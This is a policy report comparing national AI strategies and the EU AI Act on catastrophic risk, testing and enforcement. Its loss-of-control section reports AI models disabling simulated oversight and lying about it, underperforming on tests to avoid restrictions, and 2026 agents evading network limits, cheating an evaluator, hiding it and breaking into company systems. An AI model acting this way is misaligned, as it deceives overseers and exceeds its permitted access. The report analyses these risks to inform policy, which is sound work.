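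### The six questions applied

| Provision | Risk named? | Action? | Agency? | Deadline? | Money? | Consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Partly: unpredictable systems | Research programme, hackathon | DARPA, with CAISI and others | No | No amount | No |
| Evaluations ecosystem | Partly: unreliable systems | Guidelines, test sites, meetings | NIST, CAISI and others | Twice-yearly meetings only | No amount | No |
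| Incident response | Yes: failures in critical services | Standards, revised playbooks | NIST, CAISI and others | No | No | No |
| Frontier-model testing | Yes: cyberattacks, weapons, new vulnerabilities | Tests, recruitment | CAISI | No | No | No |
| Biosecurity | Yes: harmful pathogens | Mandatory screening, data sharing | None for screening; the White House science office for data sharing | No | No | Partly: enforcement of an unspecified kind |
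| Export controls | Yes: adversaries getting advanced chips | Monitoring, new controls | Commerce and others | No | No | Partly: trade penalties if allies undercut the controls |
| Security of AI systems | Yes: theft, sabotage, malicious inputs | Standards, guidance, information sharing | Defence, homeland security, intelligence | No | No | No |

The plan does well on the first three questions. Most bullets name a lead agency, while many strategies name none at all. However, the DNA screening rule, the plan's strongest safety measure, has no lead agency. The column contains almost nothing on deadlines or money, and the same is true of the other 70 bullets. None has a completion date or a dollar amount.

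This is partly because the plan isn't binding and Congress controls federal spending. But the administration could set deadlines when it wanted to. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, one of the three executive orders that Trump signed the same day gave the commerce secretary 90 days to set up an AI export programme. Jenny Marron of IAPS pointed out that all three orders concerned the parts of the plan that promote American AI. None dealt with testing, biosecurity or incident response. The subjects chosen for the orders are better evidence of the administration's priorities than the empty columns are.

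### AGI and loss of control

A search of the plan's text finds no mention of AGI, superintelligence, existential risk, catastrophe or loss of control. The word "control" appears often, but mostly in "export controls".

Mowshowitz writes that the plan does not refer to AGI under any other name either. This is a little too strong, because the chapter on secure data centres mentions the "vastly expanded capabilities" that future AI systems could have, and the introduction promises to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". These phrases could cover AGI, but they do not describe it. A coder might count them as references to AGI under a lenient rule, but would give the plan a zero under a strict one.

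He also thinks the drafters were preparing for AGI as best they could without admitting it. The chapters on control research and frontier testing fit that reading, but they would equally suit an official who expects only better military software and wants it to be dependable. Readers can't tell from the text which reading is right.

Response teams would prepare for hackers and system failures, but the omission leaves no agency responsible for preparing for a model that copies itself to other computers and resists being shut down. CAISI might choose to test for such behaviour, which it could classify under "novel security vulnerabilities", but the plan does not require it to.

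The administration's vocabulary has since changed. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Provisions that divide opinion

The introduction describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. People worried about AI tend to dislike this framing because a developer or country in a race has less time for testing and less reason to stop if a test goes badly. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS accept that America has good security reasons to want to win, but they object that the framing hides the danger that powerful AI systems outside any human's control pose to both America and China. They suggest that the two countries could agree to keep features that make current systems easier to oversee, such as the step-by-step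 reasoning that models write out in ordinary language.

The same attitude shapes the chapter on international bodies. It recommends that American diplomats argue for rules that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, but does not include safety among these aims. Mowshowitz finds this odd even on the plan's own terms. A country in a race may neglect safety at home to stay ahead, but international standards are the one place where it could ask for caution without falling behind, because they bind its competitors too. Michael Depp of CNAS sees less of a change here, since the United States was already sceptical of binding international rules for AI.

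A second dispute concerns state laws. Under the plan, the White House budget office would work with agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the state's rules could make it less effective. The plan also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it defines neither "prudent" nor "unduly". The funding provision matters for catastrophic risk because some states were writing safety rules for frontier developers, while the federal government had no binding ones. Mowshowitz would welcome the provision if it discouraged laws on algorithmic discrimination, but not if it applied to New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of frontier models.

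Reviewers disagreed about how much the funding condition could pressure states. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) could find no significant source of AI-related federal money for states, so he saw little to withhold. He counted the provision among the plan's strengths, as a mild alternative to the ban on state AI laws that the Senate had just rejected. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS expected the relevant funds to grow as the government adopted more AI, and thought the condition's effect would depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related".

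Both points can be true, because the condition was weak in July 2025 but could become strong without any change to its wording. Bullock was more doubtful about a companion proposal for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. He thought the FCC's authority over telecommunications was unlikely to support any broad override of state laws. Congress continued to debate preemption more widely.

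The plan would have federal agencies contract only with developers of large language models who ensure that their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". The Federation of American Scientists' *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) objects that no standard definition of such a model exists and that officials could misuse a vague test. Caleb Withers of CNAS noted that "top-down" narrows the rule, because models often pick up leanings from their training data without anyone intending it. The executive order that put the rule into practice is milder, because, according to Mowshowitz, a vendor can satisfy the order's neutrality requirement by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions it gives the model.

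Under a related bullet, NIST would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. CSET notes that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation. The change is relevant to discrimination by AI systems, which the Federation of American Scientists considers a proven and measurable harm, but not to weapons or loss of control.

The plan's support for open-weight models is harder to judge. Developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can download and modify them. The White House has good reasons to want more of them, including their value to academic research and to businesses that can't send private data to an outside company. But the chapter doesn't discuss the risk that anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and that the developer can't take it back. It leaves the choice between open and closed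 release to the developer, and proposes computing power for researchers and help for small businesses. Withers points out that the text does not rule out later restrictions. In 2024, a Commerce Department agency concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to determine whether restrictions would ever be appropriate.

### Where reviewers agreed and why they differed

Reviewers with quite different politics (Bullock, Mowshowitz, IAPS, CNAS and the Federation of American Scientists) all praised the plan's research on interpretability and the role it gives CAISI. Most also complained that the plan lacked the means to carry it out. The Federation warned, as the administration was cutting science budgets and staff, that the plan would remain "aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines". IAPS wanted Congress to fund CAISI properly and write it into law, since no statute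 guarantees that it will exist next year.

The complaint also came from a free-market group that wants less regulation, which asked for some of the same detail as a group worried about AGI. *The New U.S. AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity*, from NTUF, the research arm of the National Taxpayers Union, welcomes the plan's emphasis on innovation but criticises it for offering ideas such as regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) without basic design principles, and for giving less weight to the risk and safety frameworks of recent years. NTUF is mostly concerned about stability and public money. It argues that policy that changes with each president makes it hard for anyone to plan, and that subsidies without safeguards can end up going to favoured industries.

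Commentators differed much more on what the plan left out, largely because they had different harms in mind. Partnership on AI is a coalition that includes companies and civil society groups. Its *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* calls for independent checks on the private systems that people and businesses use, and for more attention to false outputs and to chatbots that seem human. These measures would not necessarily make a biological attack less likely. Oscar Delaney of IAPS was concerned about unreleased models that companies use internally, which may be well ahead of anything the public or foreign rivals have. He suggested legal protection for employees who report dangers. Mowshowitz considered human extinction the most serious omission.

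Commentators also judged the plan by different standards. Mowshowitz compared it with what he had expected from this administration, and was relieved, calling it "insufficient but helpful". Others compared it with their own proposals. The Federation noted that a planned toolbox for buying AI closely matched one of its recommendations. IAPS noted that it had championed location checks for chips, and CNAS said the tests of Chinese models for censorship mirrored an idea it had submitted. These are expert judgements, but they come from people with a reason to be pleased, so I expect them to lean towards praise.

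CNAS and Bullock published on the day the plan came out, and Bullock's piece is a list of highlights, so his not mentioning a gap does not mean he had examined and dismissed it.

### If a test finds something

The common verdict is that the plan is helpful but weak on enforcement. Mowshowitz asked how the government would make sure it tests frontier models before release, and what it would do if it found a problem.

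The plan does not require developers to submit models to CAISI for testing, and it sets no point by which they should do so. A company could decline, or wait until after release, if it expected a bad result, such as a finding that its model can guide a person with no training in biology through making a dangerous virus.

CAISI would presumably report a dangerous test result to the developer and the security agencies it works with, but the plan does not say who must be told or how soon. Its provisions on sharing information cover flaws and threats that affect AI systems, and a model's ability to explain virology well is not a flaw in that sense. The public might never learn of the result, because the only test results that the White House expressly wants published, "as appropriate", are those on Chinese models' censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

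The company then decides whether to release the model. The plan doesn't let CAISI or anyone else delay the release. If the company publishes the weights, no one can undo the release. The only remaining safeguard is the screening of DNA orders, which might catch an attacker who buys from a provider that screens.

The plan enforces nearly all of its firmest demands through federal money. States risk losing grants, vendors risk losing sales, and laboratories that take research funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The obvious omission is testing of frontier models. Under the plan, a developer could lose its federal contracts if its model has a deliberate political slant, but not if the model helps people to make a virus. The government was already buying frontier systems from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could have made testing a condition of those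 contracts too.

There is a reasonable case for testing without penalties. A developer that learns of a serious danger will often fix it, if only to protect its reputation. Even if it releases the model unchanged, health and security agencies learn from the results what attackers may soon be able to do. Penalties could also backfire under a voluntary scheme, since a company that fears a blocked release can stop sharing its models. In Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, analysts raised a similar worry about a later executive order.

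That argument supports penalties together with a duty to submit models, but the administration has ruled out anything close to such a duty. The order Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber abilities of frontier models. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026).

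Events in 2026 complicate the verdict. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, and temporarily blocked access to them. These measures were far harsher than anything in the Action Plan, and they relied on powers the government already had. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

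So the government could act against a model and had a capable team to test one, but the plan never connected the team's testing to the power to act. As Transformer notes, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to what CAISI finds.

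## What other countries' plans say about safety

Under America's AI Action Plan, CAISI tests models but has no power to act on the results. Recent plans from Britain, Canada, China and Australia share that weakness, and most are vaguer than the American plan about which dangers to test for. The strongest measures against catastrophic risk are in other documents, such as the EU's AI Act.

### Britain: from AGI to growth

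The British government published its National AI Strategy in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In it, the government wrote that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes such AI would bring to Britain and the world. Non-aligned AGI is AGI whose goals differ from those of the people it is meant to serve.

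It committed the government to very little. The Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate an assessment of long-term safety and risk, but there was no date, budget or plan for responding to alarming findings. Britain named the risk plainly but gave weak or negative answers to the other five questions.

The next big British plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), does not mention AGI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, commissioned it from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, and it came out that January as an independent report with 50 recommendations. These were not binding, but the government agreed to 47 of them, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, so it is reasonable to read the plan as policy.

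Clifford expected AI to keep advancing quickly. He noted that developers had trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019. He thought similar growth was likely by 2029 and predicted that systems able to plan and act towards an objective would arrive "very soon". People who worry about loss of control often cite the same trends. Clifford concluded from these trends that investing and preparing too little is much riskier than doing too much. His plan says the government should protect citizens from the most significant risks of AI, but does not name loss of control, biological weapons or AI-enabled cyberattacks among them.

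Its main safety recommendation is to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and expand its research on how to test models, make them safer and help society withstand their effects. Clifford also wanted the government to say quickly how it would regulate frontier models. He wrote that any such regulation should make it a top priority to preserve the trust and collaboration the institute had built up. The institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so this can be read as advice against rules that would upset the companies.

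The same chapter recommends looser copyright rules for training data. It also recommends requiring every regulator to publish a yearly account of how it has promoted innovation and growth through AI, but not of the harm it has prevented. If that did not work, the government could create a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" to license trials that override a sector's rules.

The plan sets deadlines for its growth measures but gives no date or funding amount for the safety institute. The government would have six months to set out its long-term needs for computing power, and until 2030 to expand its public research computers at least twentyfold.

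A blog post from Scott Logic, a software company, called the plan "rather silent on the risks". Its complaints were about copyright, misinformation and the known faults of current models, and it described AGI as an expensive bet best left to private companies. So even a critic who wanted more on risk was concerned about different risks from those in the 2021 strategy.

Six weeks after the plan came out, Kyle himself acknowledged a version of the risk it had left out. In the written statement to UK Parliament that renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, he said the international scientific report on AI safety had warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that Britain could not afford to ignore such risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025).

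The government was therefore more concerned about loss of control than its plan suggests, and it had an institute working on the problem. But the institute cannot make companies do anything. Britain has no overarching legal framework for AI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Existing regulators apply five general principles, including safety, within their own sectors.

### Canada: money for testing

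Canada's 2017 strategy was mainly about research and talent, as the Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* notes. The government proposed an AI bill in 2022, but it never became law. On 4 June 2026, the government published a new strategy, AI for All. A government press release, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), describes security and safety as "paramount" in the new strategy.

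Safety is the first of the six pillars in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, but that pillar mostly covers privacy, the protection of children online, deepfakes and biased algorithms. The Canadian government cares about safety mainly because people will not adopt technology they consider dangerous. The strategy reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It then presents low literacy and low trust as the obstacles to wider use, without considering whether that fear might be justified.

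Two measures in the safety pillar bear on frontier models. The first is $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Global Government Forum, 2026) puts spending on the whole strategy at C$2 billion or more, so the institute's share is less than 2.5%. The strategy provides the same amount to help artists and other creators use AI. America's AI Action Plan, by comparison, gives no figure for testing. The Canadian government also promises that the evaluations will be "transparent", so the public may see the results.

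The second is a promise to work with frontier AI companies and other countries to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats. The strategy puts no agency in charge of this work and does not describe what would happen if a company declined to cooperate.

Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* lists five gaps:

- clear timelines and oversight
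- details of the promised privacy and online safety laws
- regulation of big technology companies
- an estimate of job losses
- controls on the environmental effects of data centres

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the missing timetable one of the strategy's biggest blind spots and said it was unclear who in government was responsible for results. Opposition parties made similar complaints. The strategy does set dates for some economic goals, such as raising the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

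These criticisms match the questions about deadlines, agencies and consequences quite well. But the list includes neither biological weapons nor loss of control. A revised strategy could fill all five gaps and still not specify what the government would do if its own institute found a model to be dangerous.

### China: extreme risks in technical guidance

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs came out three days after the American plan. Its 13 points call on all countries to cooperate on AI, and the tenth is about safety. It proposes timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, emergency response, and ways to prevent misuse by tracing AI services. The plan phrases every proposal as something "we need to" do, and gives no agency, date or budget for any of them. It is a diplomatic document that does not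 set policy for China, so it falls outside the definition of a national AI strategy.

*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, is much closer to one. China's cabinet, the State Council, addressed it to every ministry and province. It aims for the adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The last of its 14 numbered policy items deals with safety. It lists opaque models, false outputs and biased algorithms as problems, and says the government would set up systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates the whole initiative, but the safety item has no deadline, budget or penalty of its own.

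Translation makes Chinese documents harder to compare with others. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. The translators of AI Plus chose "safety" or "security" case by case, so a count of "safety" in the English text partly measures their choices.

Neither plan mentions people losing control of AI, but a set of technical guidelines published in September 2025 does. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes these guidelines, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a standards body and a cybersecurity centre issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework covers nearly 30 risks, including that terrorists could use AI to get knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI systems could escape human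 control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework brought existential risks into policy considerations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described one of its aims as protecting humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025).

The framework's first version, from 2024, already mentioned AI developing self-awareness beyond human control as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

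The framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons, which refers to misuse, where dangerous information reaches the wrong people. Someone searching for "loss of control" could easily mistake this for a warning about humans losing control of AI. The framework discusses that risk in a separate appendix, where the first principle is that people should keep the final decision at critical stages.

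The framework's proposed remedies are less substantial than its list of risks. It would have developers leave sensitive material out of their training data to prevent weapons misuse, and it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations involving loss of control. These controls are a sensible precaution, but they work only if the operator can still reach the system and the system has not found a way around them. They would not stop a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's computers. The framework discusses the risks of open models, but its only remedy for them is to strengthen the assessment of security flaws.

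The framework is not binding, but China tends to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States. Four months after the first version, the standards body published a draft list of technical standards for carrying it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for a domestic audience, partly because the regulator released it at China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later. They also caution that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that the government still gives more weight to development than to risk.

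China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is a good test of how far the concern had spread, because five-year plans are among the country's most authoritative policy documents and shape budgets for years. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, reviews all 30 mentions of AI in the text published in March 2026. The plan calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", although the Chinese term for AGI can equally mean general-purpose AI. The only specific risks it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

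According to the newsletter, general wording is sensible in a document that has to last five years, which is fair. But six months after the framework named weapons and loss of control, neither appeared in the more powerful text. China also has a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, called CnAISDA. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), its creation shows that ideas about AI safety can spread between very different political systems.

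### When a law covers the risk

The European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025. The plan's five areas are computing power, data, the use of AI in industry, skills, and easier compliance with the AI Act, and none of them is the safety of frontier models. A coder who looked only at this plan would place the EU near the bottom on catastrophic risk, which is far too low.

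The AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act's preamble mentions weapons and problems with keeping AI under human control. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to show they comply, makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

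The Act also settles the question that the American plan leaves open. Under the Act as passed, the Commission can from August 2026 fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Repeating this in an action plan would add nothing, because the duties already bind companies.

When a national plan omits safety, a law can fill the gap only as far as its requirements and penalties go. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for any frontier developer. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines.

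In 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it dropped that approach in favour of relying on existing laws, and promised A$29.9 million for a new AI Safety Institute. The plan therefore contains more about safety testing than the EU's, even though Australian law requires much less of frontier developers.

Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 is organised around digital infrastructure, data and research. The country has no frontier developers, so the frontier risk it faces comes mostly from abroad. Its government cannot inspect a model in a Californian laboratory, and a threat to fine the developer would have little effect.

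As a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenya still has some say in how others test models. It can also protect its hospitals and power grid from attacks and watch for outbreaks of disease. Most of those measures would normally appear in a health or cybersecurity plan, so their absence from an AI strategy is weak evidence that a country has neglected them.

### Indexes that score countries

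Several organisations publish indexes that score whole countries on AI, which in principle avoids judging a government by one document. According to the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025), some emphasise innovation and investment, while others cover ethics, governance or skills. The largest index covers 195 countries and scores how ready a government is to use AI, which is largely unrelated to how prepared it is for an AI catastrophe.

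The Global Index on Responsible AI is closer to the subject because one of its five dimensions is trust and safety. Its second edition compares 135 countries. The EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that many countries that have adopted strategies and laws still lack the enforcement tools and institutions to protect people. But the index is about human rights, and a country could do well on it with no policy on frontier models.

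*Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these indexes with a category for existential risk. It has six pillars and gives each of 40 countries a score out of 100. It grew out of a broader index of AI governance, whose latest edition, *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), also covers 40 countries, using 43 indicators.

| Pillar | What goes into the score |
| --- | --- |
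| Governance environment | A UN agency's cybersecurity index; reported AI incidents, where more incidents lower the score |
| National institutions | Whether the country has an AI safety institute, network or laboratory |
| Governance instruments | Laws, technical guides and policy frameworks related to AI safety |
| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety |
| International participation | How many of ten summits, statements and dialogues the country or its people joined |
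| Existential safety | The government's planning (60%) and the grades of its AI companies (40%) |

The United States came first with 76.0, followed by Britain with 74.6, China with 72.7 and South Korea with 70.3. Twelve countries scored above 40, and the other 28 scored between 15.8 and 27.9. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developed countries are generally better prepared, but that planning for existential risk is lacking everywhere.

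That last conclusion is the index's best-known finding, but the evidence for it is thin. Zeng and colleagues marked government planning as absent in all 40 countries. They do not explain what would earn a better mark, so nobody can check how close Britain came with its sentence on AGI, its 2023 summit or its institute. "Absent" is defensible if the standard is a full strategy for preventing human extinction, which none of these governments had. A less strict standard would probably have separated Britain from a country such as Peru. Because every country got the same mark, 60% of this pillar does not distinguish between them.

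The remaining 40% comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave six companies in 2024 for their existential safety strategy. Anthropic got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, OpenAI a D−, and Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI an F. Google DeepMind counts as British. The other 37 countries have no graded company.

A rough calculation shows the effect. On the scale in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F nothing, which puts a D at about 1.0. Suppose that the index averages a country's companies and converts the grades in proportion:

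- Britain: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (1.0 ÷ 4.3 × 100) ≈ 9 out of 100
- United States: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (0.5 ÷ 4.3 × 100) ≈ 5 out of 100

On these assumptions, Britain would score higher than the United States, even though the best-graded company is American, because Meta and xAI lower the American average. A country's score would also rise if its lowest-graded developer moved abroad.

The other pillars also have problems. Much of what they count as AI safety is cybersecurity. The law listed for the United States is a 2015 act on sharing information about hacking. For China it is the Cybersecurity Law, and for Britain the Online Safety Act. The index omits the EU's AI Act, so France and the Netherlands appear to have no AI safety law, even though the Act applies to both and is the strictest in force anywhere. The index's text also includes New Zealand among nine countries with both a law and a framework,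 but its appendix shows no such law for New Zealand and lists both for Singapore.

Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security is part of the security ministry and uses AI to fight crime. It has been mistaken for a national AI safety institution, possibly because Spanish, like Chinese, has one word for both safety and security.

The ranking also went out of date almost at once, because it appeared in February 2025, before the US and British institutes changed their names and China published its second framework. It puts China third, and its main institutional backers are Chinese, with funding from the major projects programme of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. But nothing in the data suggests that the backers favoured China, which received an F for existential safety.

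The index is a useful directory of institutes and summits as of early 2025. It is a poor guide to how well any country would handle a dangerous model, and its scores cannot replace reading what each government has promised.

### The plans side by side

The table applies the six questions to each plan and, for comparison, to the AI Act. Each row covers the provisions closest to catastrophic risk. Britain's 2021 strategy is the only plan here that names AGI as a danger, but it includes almost no measures to address it. Canada and Australia fund testing but say little about the risks that concern them. Only the AI Act has an entry under consequences.

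| Document | Risk named? | Action? | Agency? | Deadline? | Money? | Consequence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, National AI Strategy (2021) | Yes: non-aligned AGI | Assess long-term risk | Office for AI | No | No | No |
| Britain, AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025) | No | Expand safety research and model testing | AI Safety Institute | No | No amount | No |
| Canada, AI for All (2026) | Partly: cyber and national security threats | Evaluate models, track risks, work with companies | Canadian AI Safety Institute for evaluations | No | $50 million | No |
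| China, Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | Partly: misuse in general | Testing, shared information, emergency response | No | No | No | No |
| China, AI Plus (2025) | Partly: opaque models, false outputs, bias | Monitoring, warning, emergency response | State planning agency, for the whole initiative | No | No amount | No |
| EU, AI Continent Action Plan (2025) | Left to the AI Act | Help companies comply with the Act | European Commission | No | No amount for safety | Left to the AI Act |
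| Australia, National AI Plan (2025) | Partly: emerging risks in general | Set up a safety institute | AI Safety Institute | Early 2026, for opening it | A$29.9 million | No |
| *For comparison:* EU, AI Act (2024) | Yes: weapons, problems of human control | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | AI Office of the European Commission | August 2025 for new models | Not set in the Act | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of a model |

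## Risks the plans leave out, measured against scientific assessments

Identifying what a national plan omits requires an independent list of risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides the most widely backed one. The governments at the Bletchley summit initiated the series, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and over 100 experts contributed. The report covers eight emerging risks of general-purpose AI. Four of these (fraud, manipulation, unreliable systems and over-reliance on AI) are serious but mostly fall short of catastrophe. The other four are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and effects on jobs. National plans often include measures against such weapons or cyberattacks, but hardly any against loss of control, and their measures on jobs assume fairly modest losses.

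The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, has a broader scope. The two assessments are not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Neither recommends policies, so a plan can differ from them without being wrong.

Most of the plans came out before either document. But the first edition of the safety report, from January 2025, already covered loss of control, and Canada published its strategy four months after the second edition.

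| Risk | Place in Bengio and colleagues' report | Closest measure in the plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Its own section | American research on interpretability and control |
| Automated AI research | Part of the section on future capabilities | None |
| Concentration of power | No section | Public computing power and open models, mainly for growth |
| Failures among interacting agents | Part of the section on reliability | None |
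| Racing between states | Part of the chapter on risk management | China's call for cooperation, in a diplomatic document |
| Large-scale job loss | Its own section | Training and retraining |
| Moral status of AI systems | No section | None |

### Loss of control

Experts do not agree on what counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN panel uses it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that engineers end after a week could qualify under the UN definition but not under the narrower one.

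Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, deal with this by distinguishing three degrees. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature on severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). The last column of the table is this report's addition and lists government measures that could still help once an event of that degree had begun.

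| Degree | What it covers | What could still help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | Monitoring, narrow permissions, incident reports |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | An emergency plan, authority to disconnect systems, backups for critical services |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction | Nothing; only prevention works |

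Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at the level of economic damage that American agencies use to classify an event as national in scale. They use economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the two scales are less separate than they look. They also warn that none of the boundaries is exact. The degrees still help planners, because a government can prepare to recover from the first two but can only try to prevent the third.

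Humans could lose control of an AI system if it has the ability to escape oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that allows it. The tendency can arise because training rewards a measurable stand-in for what developers want, and a model can learn to pursue the stand-in instead. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might also hide its actions or resist shutdown, since either would help it reach the goal.

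Until 2026 the evidence on loss of control came mostly from laboratories. Models that researchers told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of their actions. Other models scored lower than usual on tests when they learned that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". His report nonetheless concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in the strong sense.

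Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the UN panel's summary of its brief on the case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

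By the degrees above, this looks like a Deviation, because people stopped it and the known damage was limited. Ordinary security failures also played a large part. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as listing faults in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. A firm could fix all of those, but it cannot fix the goal of cheating in the same way. No developer had assigned that goal, and better planning skills would make it more dangerous. The panel gives no probability for severe loss of control. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it warns against treating that uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

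A plan that addressed the risk would probably start with the setting in which an AI system operates, because governments can regulate that without first solving open problems in computer science. Stix and colleagues recommend asking where a system will work, what it can access from there, and what it has permission to do. A government could, for example, bar agents from changing power grid settings without a person's approval. It could also require tests for attempts to evade oversight, and name the official who can order a data centre to disconnect a system within a set number of hours.

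The American research programme might eventually make such rules easier to write, but it does not replace them. Some laws go further than the plans. Like the EU's code of practice, California's law of September 2025 covers loss of control, which developers must report as a critical incident.

### Automated AI research

AI developers already use AI to write training code, design hardware and generate data. If AI systems took over most of the remaining research, each better model would speed up work on the next, and capabilities could advance faster than people can test models and write rules for them.

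Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study that asked how likely it was that six years' worth of AI progress would soon take only two. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. On a test of research engineering, AI agents beat people at two-hour tasks but did worse than them at eight-hour ones. That result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

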